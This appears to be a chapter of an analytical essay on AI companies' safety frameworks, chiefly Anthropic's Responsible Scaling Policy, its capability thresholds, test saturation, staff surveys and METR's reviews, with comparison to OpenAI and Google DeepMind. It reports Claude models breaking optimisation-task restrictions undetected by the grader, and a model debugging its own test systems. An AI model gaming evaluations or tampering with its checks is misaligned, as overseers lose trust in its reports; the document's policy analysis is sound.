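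The commenter who concluded that Anthropic had not changed the rule still thought the five tasks were a poor early warning because they seemed no easier than the class they came from. The small sample makes this worse. A model that could pass 60% of all such tasks would be over the red line, but given five at random, it would pass fewer than three and miss the cutoff about 32% of the time. The commenter acknowledged that allowing ten tries per task might make the test more cautious than it looked.

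Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports some smaller lapses. The company finished one set of tests three days late, and its rules on recording changes to the example tasks were unclear. On some tests, it skipped standard techniques that might have raised the model's score slightly. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk.

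Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, turned the self-replication cutoff into an early warning, which Anthropic called a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more tests, and the company would speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer follow automatically. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and now thought self-replication abilities did not call for ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. In their place, it added a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress.

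Anthropic also stopped fixing the tests in advance. Staff now had to argue, using whichever tests they thought best, that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Both reasons are fair, but outsiders could no longer compare a score with a number that Anthropic had chosen before it saw the model.

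The interval between full assessments grew from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The change matters more than it may seem. By Anthropic's own informal estimate, improvements made after the first stage of training were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. Between two assessments, a model might therefore gain a factor of four from larger training runs and better algorithms, and a further factor from these later improvements:

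- with a three-month interval, 4 × 3^(1/4) ≈ 5.3
- with a six-month interval, 4 × 3^(1/2) ≈ 6.9

The old sixfold buffer would have covered a gain of 5.3 but not one of 6.9. Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in the same revision.

Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the models of the time, but he objected to the wording because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. The company could check after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, and so start a full assessment late without breaking its rule. He did not expect Anthropic to do this, but he worried that vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to state what a company has committed to, and that a less careful company could adopt the same wording.

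### The biology safeguards of May 2025

Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The company expected that it might go a long time without being able to show that a model was close to a threshold or to rule out the risk.

In May 2025 this happened with biology, and Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had published no number for it, was unsure how to choose one, and kept its list of worrying abilities confidential.

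Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, he wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a great deal of effort, including a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

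This trial is closer to the harm than any written test, because a novice who wanted to misuse biology would have to do laboratory work as well as answer questions. It suggests that test scores overstated the practical help models could give. It does not show that the safeguards were a mistake, because a trial of this size can miss a modest effect and models have improved since. If, for illustration, the safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent half the harm of a $200 billion catastrophe, then by the formula c/(rL) they are worth having once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%, a risk that a trial with 153 people cannot distinguish from zero.

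For a harm this large, it makes sense to act when the risk can't be ruled out. But such a trigger is hard to switch off, because justifying the removal of the safeguards would take the same evidence that Anthropic could not produce in the first place.

The trigger changed what the company built. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Claude much harder to misuse in this area. Researchers prioritized classifiers that block dangerous requests, largely because the policy required models to withstand attempts to get around their safeguards. Many departments then had to run the classifiers in products, keep their costs down and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

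### Rule-out tests and saturation

Once ASL-3 was in place, Anthropic had to show that each new model was below the thresholds for the next level. In biology, that threshold concerned help for state weapons programmes. In AI research, it was the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had by then separated this from the ability to speed up progress dramatically.

Anthropic used rule-out tests, in which a score below the cutoff counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A score above the cutoff doesn't prove that the model has the ability, but it leads to closer scrutiny. The cutoff therefore has to be low enough that a model with the ability would almost never score below it.

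Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the scores fed into the decision. Staff tested several versions of the model saved during training. Some had no safety training, because refusals may hide what a model can do. The final assessment included every version's scores, so a good result from any of them counted. One team wrote a report and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed.

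The tests quickly stopped being useful. The table compares the results Anthropic published for Opus 4 with those it published six months later for Opus 4.5. Several figures come from a model's best run rather than an average of its runs.

| Test | Cutoff | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code, hard version | 100 times faster | 73 times | 252 times |
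| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 3.0 times | 16.5 times |
| Improving a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.975 |
| Training a four-legged robot to move | 1 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 9% | 69% |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (error, so lower is better) | 5.3 | 6.15 | 5.71 |
| Suite of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.604 |
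| Fixing real software bugs, hard subset | over 50% | 40% | 47% |

Opus 4 reached one of these eight cutoffs, and only in a single run. Opus 4.5 reached five. A ninth test, from the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, had already saturated by May 2025: models scored too high to be distinguished by it. It required models to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file, and the cutoff was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 33%, and Anthropic declared the test no longer valid for ruling anything out. In November it said the same of the suite that contains the first six tests in the table. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had also exceeded most of the company's cutoffs for short tasks.

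Some of the scores were also less exact than they look. Opus 4.5 exceeded the cutoff for small research projects by 0.004. On the same suite, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440 and the newer Opus 4 only 0.355. Anthropic suspected this was partly because staff had tuned the prompts for the older model. If prompts can account for even a tenth of that gap, their effect is larger than the margin by which Opus 4.5 exceeded the cutoff. The tools a model is given also affect its score. On one test, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard set.

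High scores could be misleading too. Two other versions of the test on low-level code restricted which changes a model could make. The testing software repeatedly prompted the model to look for further improvements, and recent Claude models often broke the restrictions in response. The automatic grader did not detect this. Anthropic dropped both versions because their scores reflected both skill and a willingness to break instructions.

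After the scores crossed the cutoffs, Anthropic still ruled out the threshold, mainly on the grounds that the tests are much easier than a junior researcher's job. A 200-fold speed-up of the low-level code represents about eight hours of human work, and the hardest compiler cases about 40. A junior researcher has to stay on course for weeks, work with colleagues and judge what is worth doing. The argument is reasonable and fits the logic of rule-out tests. But outsiders could check the tests more easily than any other part of the assessment, and Anthropic had no harder tests ready to replace them.

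The biology results followed a similar course, although the numbers are harder to compare. Outside partners helped Anthropic choose a lower and an upper bound for each test in one set of six. Opus 4 was clearly below the lower, or rule-out, bound on four. On one of the others, half the answers from Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 were above it. Anthropic also found that models could score very high on some tests by recalling or looking up published results. In a later trial with experts, participants using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher than those using earlier models, but their work still contained critical errors that made it unusable. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic concluded that both models were below the threshold, but that the case was less clear than it would like, partly because it had limited access to information about the likely attackers.

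Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's current cyber security tests. No safeguard depended on them, because the policy had no formal threshold for cyber attacks.

### Sixteen members of staff

As the tests lost their value, Anthropic relied more on its employees' judgment. It had asked four employees about Opus 4 and 18 about Opus 4.5, and most of the 18 were among the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool. None thought that either model could fully replace a junior researcher. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the decision rested primarily on qualitative impressions and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought that the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, but some thought that it might already be close with sufficiently powerful ones.

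The survey originally had two cutoffs. Staff would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its boost to their productivity was below threefold. For Opus 4.5, the median was a 100% improvement (2 times), which was below the cutoff, but the mean was 220% (3.2 times), which would have been above it. A median is a sensible choice when a few people give very high estimates, but here that choice determined whether the model fell below the productivity cutoff.

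If the 16 people were a random sample, zero yes answers would be consistent with at most about 17% of all staff saying yes, at the 95% confidence level, which is enough to rule out a majority. For the four people who assessed Opus 4, the limit is 53%, so that survey could not rule one out. A larger sample would not settle whether the employees are right, because they were predicting how a model would perform in a job that nobody had given it.

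In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the risks of the company's models. Anthropic had argued in the report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. It thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of the work.

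The missing answer matters little, since having 15 answers instead of 16 raises the limit only from 17% to 18%. The mistake is still odd, given how few answers there were and how much depended on them.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had evidence beyond what Anthropic had presented, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. The decision to release the model looks right, but some of the evidence for it appeared only after people had been using the model for some time.

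Another weakness, which Anthropic disclosed itself, is that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic found no sign that the model had dangerous aims and did not consider the risk significant this time, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept changes to test code that they don't fully understand.

By then Anthropic had made this threshold matter less. A model that crossed it would need ASL-3 security, which Claude already had, and a written argument that it would not cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. In November 2025 the company decided to write one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This was a good solution where the safeguard was a document, but it would not have worked for thresholds whose safeguards the company could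 not yet provide.

### Costly thresholds and version 3.0

Karnofsky worried about those thresholds. People at Anthropic generally understood the next ones to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could do the company great damage. He expected little public benefit, because competitors would carry on and the evidence would be too uncertain to persuade governments to act.

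He describes feeling enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure. He thinks a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable, as the biology safeguards turned out to be. When people think a target is impossible, they may stop working towards it and start arguing about whether it applies.

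The published scores give some support to his claim that the pressure did not corrupt the assessments. The Gujarat auditors reported plants as just under the limit when the true readings were over it, whereas Anthropic reported a score of 0.604, just over its cutoff of 0.6. The company had room for judgement afterwards, when it decided what a score over the cutoff meant, and outsiders would find pressure at that stage much harder to detect.

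Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fifth version in 29 months, took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but protection against state-backed theft is now a recommendation for the whole industry. A single AI research threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, replaced the two earlier ones. A public roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic intends to meet but does not treat as binding.

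The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and any internal model that could pose significant further risk. Each report assesses the overall danger and gives Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. This follows from Karnofsky's argument that staff should find it easier to record a finding of high risk if it does not automatically stop the company's work.

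Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others wrote that people had chosen careers partly because they trusted the policy. The critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards, but not to remove the commitment to stop if the safeguards were missing, which many of them considered the purpose of the policy. They argued that a commitment means little if a company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes difficult to keep.

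Karnofsky answers that he always expected large changes to a new kind of policy and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core aim. He also points out that the policy had long allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving a stronger impression.

The critics have the better case if the policy is judged by its 2023 text. Anthropic wrote that it would manage its plans and finances so it could afford a pause. The only exception it described was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before using that exception. It added the broader exception, for competitors who lacked equivalent safeguards, a year later in a footnote to version 2.0. Readers knew the details could change, because Anthropic had reserved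 the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, but they still had good reason to expect a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but later viewed it more favorably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they doubt that a report admitting to such risks would cause as much alarm as a pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

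Their other concern is that Anthropic largely assesses itself. It sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if the company has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", which means roughly that it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.6 could not replace even a junior researcher, so this rule would not have required outside review of the report in which METR found the miscounted answer.

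## Anthropic's trigger for doubled AI progress

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" once it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. It has reworded the threshold twice since version 3.0 of its policy, in April and July 2026. Version 3.4, the July text, was still current in mid-November and gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and must find it plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

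Anthropic's models still look some way from replacing its whole research staff, so the question in practice has been whether AI progress has doubled. Anthropic tests for replacement with CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August assessment, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its researchers would score about 85%. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic still did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to replacing them.

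### From a 9-fold year to an 81-fold year

Anthropic's example starts with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold increase in effective compute. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in that year. Doubling the 9-fold increase to 18-fold would give only log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3 ordinary years of progress. If compute still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient within the year, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress.

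Version 3.0 had described the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity, and Anthropic said in April that it meant progress. Because the period was fixed, outsiders could look up what happened in it. But a company could double that pace by buying more chips or hiring more people, without AI doing any of the research.

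The July wording replaces the fixed period with two baselines, and progress must be double both. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. This rate rises when the company buys more compute, so spending alone cannot trigger the threshold. The second is the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models. It matters if research is getting harder. For example, if progress would have fallen by half without AI, but AI help kept it level, it would be double the first baseline without speeding up. Anthropic decided that this should not count.

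The new test is closer to Anthropic's concern that AI will build better AI at an increasing pace, but it is harder to check because the first baseline is an estimate of something that never happened. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Doubled productivity

If Anthropic had chosen the other reading in April, it might already have been at the threshold, because the median employee in its Opus 4.5 survey had reported doubled productivity.

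Researchers' work is only one of the things that determine progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out a simple model of the others. Better algorithms and more training compute both raise capability, and finding better algorithms takes computing for experiments as well as labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. The speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to

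√(labour × experiment compute)

so labour has to become four times as productive to double that speed. Applying this to Anthropic's 9-fold year, with compute growing as usual, gives the following.

| Staff productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Effective scale-up in a year | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 27-fold | 1.5 |
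| 9 times | 3 | 81-fold | 2 |

Doubling productivity therefore speeds up progress by only about a fifth. Cotra thinks the productivity gain needed to double progress today is probably closer to 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, though she calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain, about 12 times, from internal models.

People disagree about how far to trust such reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the amount of code merged per engineer has risen steeply since 2025. Kwa, also at METR, argues that a large rise in code need not mean an equal rise in useful research, though some colleagues disagree with his model. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it and can try more ideas, but they may not find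 good ones any more often.

Progress can also jump without much help from AI. Claude Mythos Preview arrived several months ahead of Anthropic's earlier capability trend, and the company believes AI assistance did not cause the jump. A rule based only on the trend could have fired for the wrong reason, and one based only on staff productivity could have fired much too early.

### The August report

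Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

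METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 gives 76-fold progress in a year, while a factor of two gives 81-fold, and no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish them. The public wording was accurate, but it made a result that was too close to call look like one below the threshold.

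According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic had last changed the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He worries more about the general habit of rewording thresholds, because he now expects an AI company to do it whenever a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. That didn't happen here, since Anthropic declared the reworded threshold met four months later.

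A doubling could give little warning if the acceleration keeps growing. In the August report, Anthropic called it a "potential early warning" of something worse, a year in which advances in AI speed up further AI research and effective compute grows between 10^3-fold and 10^10-fold. At the ordinary rate of nine-fold a year, that is roughly 3 to 10 years of progress in one. The trigger, two years of progress in one, is not far below the bottom of that range.

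### METR's estimate

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model access for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

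The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had climbed the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate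 from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Someone who saw only the released models could more easily attribute the change to a single jump at Mythos.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Such tasks have clear answers, and Lorica cautions that the finding may not carry over to messier work. The policy refers to capabilities in aggregate, so an index built from benchmarks is again a proxy for them.

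METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This share matters more than it may seem, because of the first baseline. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.18. Then

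1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

so progress had almost doubled compared with the past, but was only about 1.6 times what Anthropic could have expected without AI. With the same 80% share, the measured rate would have to reach about 2.7 before progress was double both baselines.

The calculation is rough, and METR calls its estimate of the share substantially uncertain. Cotra concluded from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but she compared the new rate only with the fastest earlier one. The observed figures leave room to argue reasonably that Anthropic had or had not crossed it.

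### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic announced the crossing in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment and its review of the August report three days later.

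On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed another version of the prospectus, which said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The two statements are compatible because the system card covered one model and the filing covered the company's whole research programme. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

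Allowing an expectation to count makes sense for this kind of risk, because by the time a benchmark trend shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old and the company may have moved on to stronger models. Anthropic described much of its evidence as coming from "lagging indicators". A forecast lets the company act earlier, but leaves a great deal to its own judgement. The filing does not identify the future models, when Anthropic expects them, or how much acceleration it expects.

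METR's report probably made the question harder to put off by drawing attention to how close the August estimate had been to the threshold. But before METR published, Anthropic had already written that a crossing might be imminent, so the order of events doesn't show that the review caused the declaration.

### What the crossing triggers

Anthropic's policy does not require a pause at this threshold. It lists measures that the company plans to have in place:

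- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and goals, including study of the model's internal workings
- an internal team better at finding ways around the safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them
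- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review

Progress on these goals is uneven. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company reached its goal for finding ways around its safeguards, using an automated system that it compared with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. It had launched the security projects by April, but that doesn't mean they are complete.

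The logging plan was still incomplete in August. Mowshowitz describes one monitor that read only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding tools. Researchers then examined about 50 flagged transcripts a week. An intermediate filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true alarms.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a top state that tried to steal its models nor its own chief executive could misuse them. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally. It promises to delay development where necessary if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes a similar promise if all competitors with such models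 can show that they have contained the risk. Both conditions depend on facts about rivals that Anthropic may be unable to establish.

A firmer rule requires outside review of reports on highly capable models if they are significantly redacted. A redaction counts as significant if it prevents readers from judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic) can decide that a redaction is significant.

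Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, with only legally necessary redactions, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning and whether the redactions are justified, but cannot reveal confidential information. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Anthropic voluntarily had METR review the August report. The Trust had not asked for a review, and the rule did not require one because Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed.

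The November declaration leaves it unclear whether this rule applies yet. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold", but Anthropic based its conclusion on its rate of progress and on models still to come. It could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that the rule therefore does not yet apply. That would be hard to reconcile with its plan to have its Risk Reports reviewed at this threshold. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last, will show which interpretation Anthropic adopts.

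Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and what the crossing implied. It was also considering changing the policy to preserve human control, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the 2 November filing. The company said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

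### What outsiders can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The concern is serious, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress might help others do the same. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell how much of the material needed to stay secret.

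Outsiders can follow the argument about the rate of progress but not the argument about its cause, which is the other part of the threshold. METR published its estimate from the index, the uncertainty around it and the lower result for all developers. But Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. Those forecasts are closest to Anthropic's basis for declaring the threshold met.

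Kaplan's December account of Anthropic's training runs adds a little information about the acceleration. If better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger runs have, that fits METR's view that compute does not explain the acceleration, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to developing those algorithms.

Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR had one important protection, the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether any findings depended on it. METR's report includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an earlier review of a different part of the August report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review,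 but the reviewers had seen only the internal report, so Anthropic had less to protect.

METR helped the public most by comparing what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. Outsiders could not have learned from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the private estimate was almost exactly two. The public still has to trust METR's judgement on whether progress has doubled, because the evidence is confidential. No second evaluator has published an estimate from that evidence, whereas in Gujarat a second engineer could repeat a pollution reading.

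Better outside measurement may not solve this. METR published another study on 20 November, this time of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment, which would give the evidence to people with authority to act on it without revealing it to competitors.

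Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different remedy, which is for the company to publish regularly how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If these evaluators each made their own estimate of the pace of AI progress and of AI's share in it, outsiders could at least see whether people with the same evidence agreed.

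## Capability levels and early-warning lines at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it is much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the top level if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the pace lasts several months. If effective compute grows 9-fold in a year, as in Anthropic's example, fitting five years of progress into one would mean a 9^5-fold increase, or about 59,000-fold. That is well inside the range for which Anthropic treats its doubling trigger as an early warning.

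OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It now tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

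| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |
| Cyber security | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
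| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold as described above |

Apart from the fivefold speed-up, these are descriptions in words. A High model needs strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release, except that High self-improvement requires only the security. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 the company had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and the framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had.

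### The tests and the people who decide

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sets a numeric "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. A score past the threshold suggests that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The framework does not list the thresholds, so readers cannot tell from a published score whether the model passed one.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the same model.

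The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, outside evaluators or experts trying to misuse the model. It weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a score past the cutoff does not automatically mean the model has crossed the threshold. If the scores stay below the cutoffs, the group may end its review without a deep dive. A dangerous model that does badly on the automated tests could therefore miss the closer examination that would have revealed the mistake, just as men with low PSA readings missed a biopsy.

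The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on each release and can do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, which makes the process more than a formality, but the reviewers still owe their positions to leaders who want to launch, a problem similar to the one the auditors in Gujarat had.

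### What changed in April 2025

The 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, rules for its models' behaviour, and investigations of influence operations.

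This is partly reasonable, because a lab can test whether a model helps with a laboratory procedure more directly than whether it will distort an election. But the criteria almost guarantee that persuasion is excluded, since political manipulation usually works slowly and its damage is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. Dropping the category also removed the level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have had to strengthen its safeguards before a release. A ban on political campaigning applies to what users do after the release.

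By contrast, Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. OpenAI returned to the subject for legal reasons in May 2026, when it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice. This framework covers harmful manipulation. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but, unlike that framework, depends on the compute thresholds in the law.

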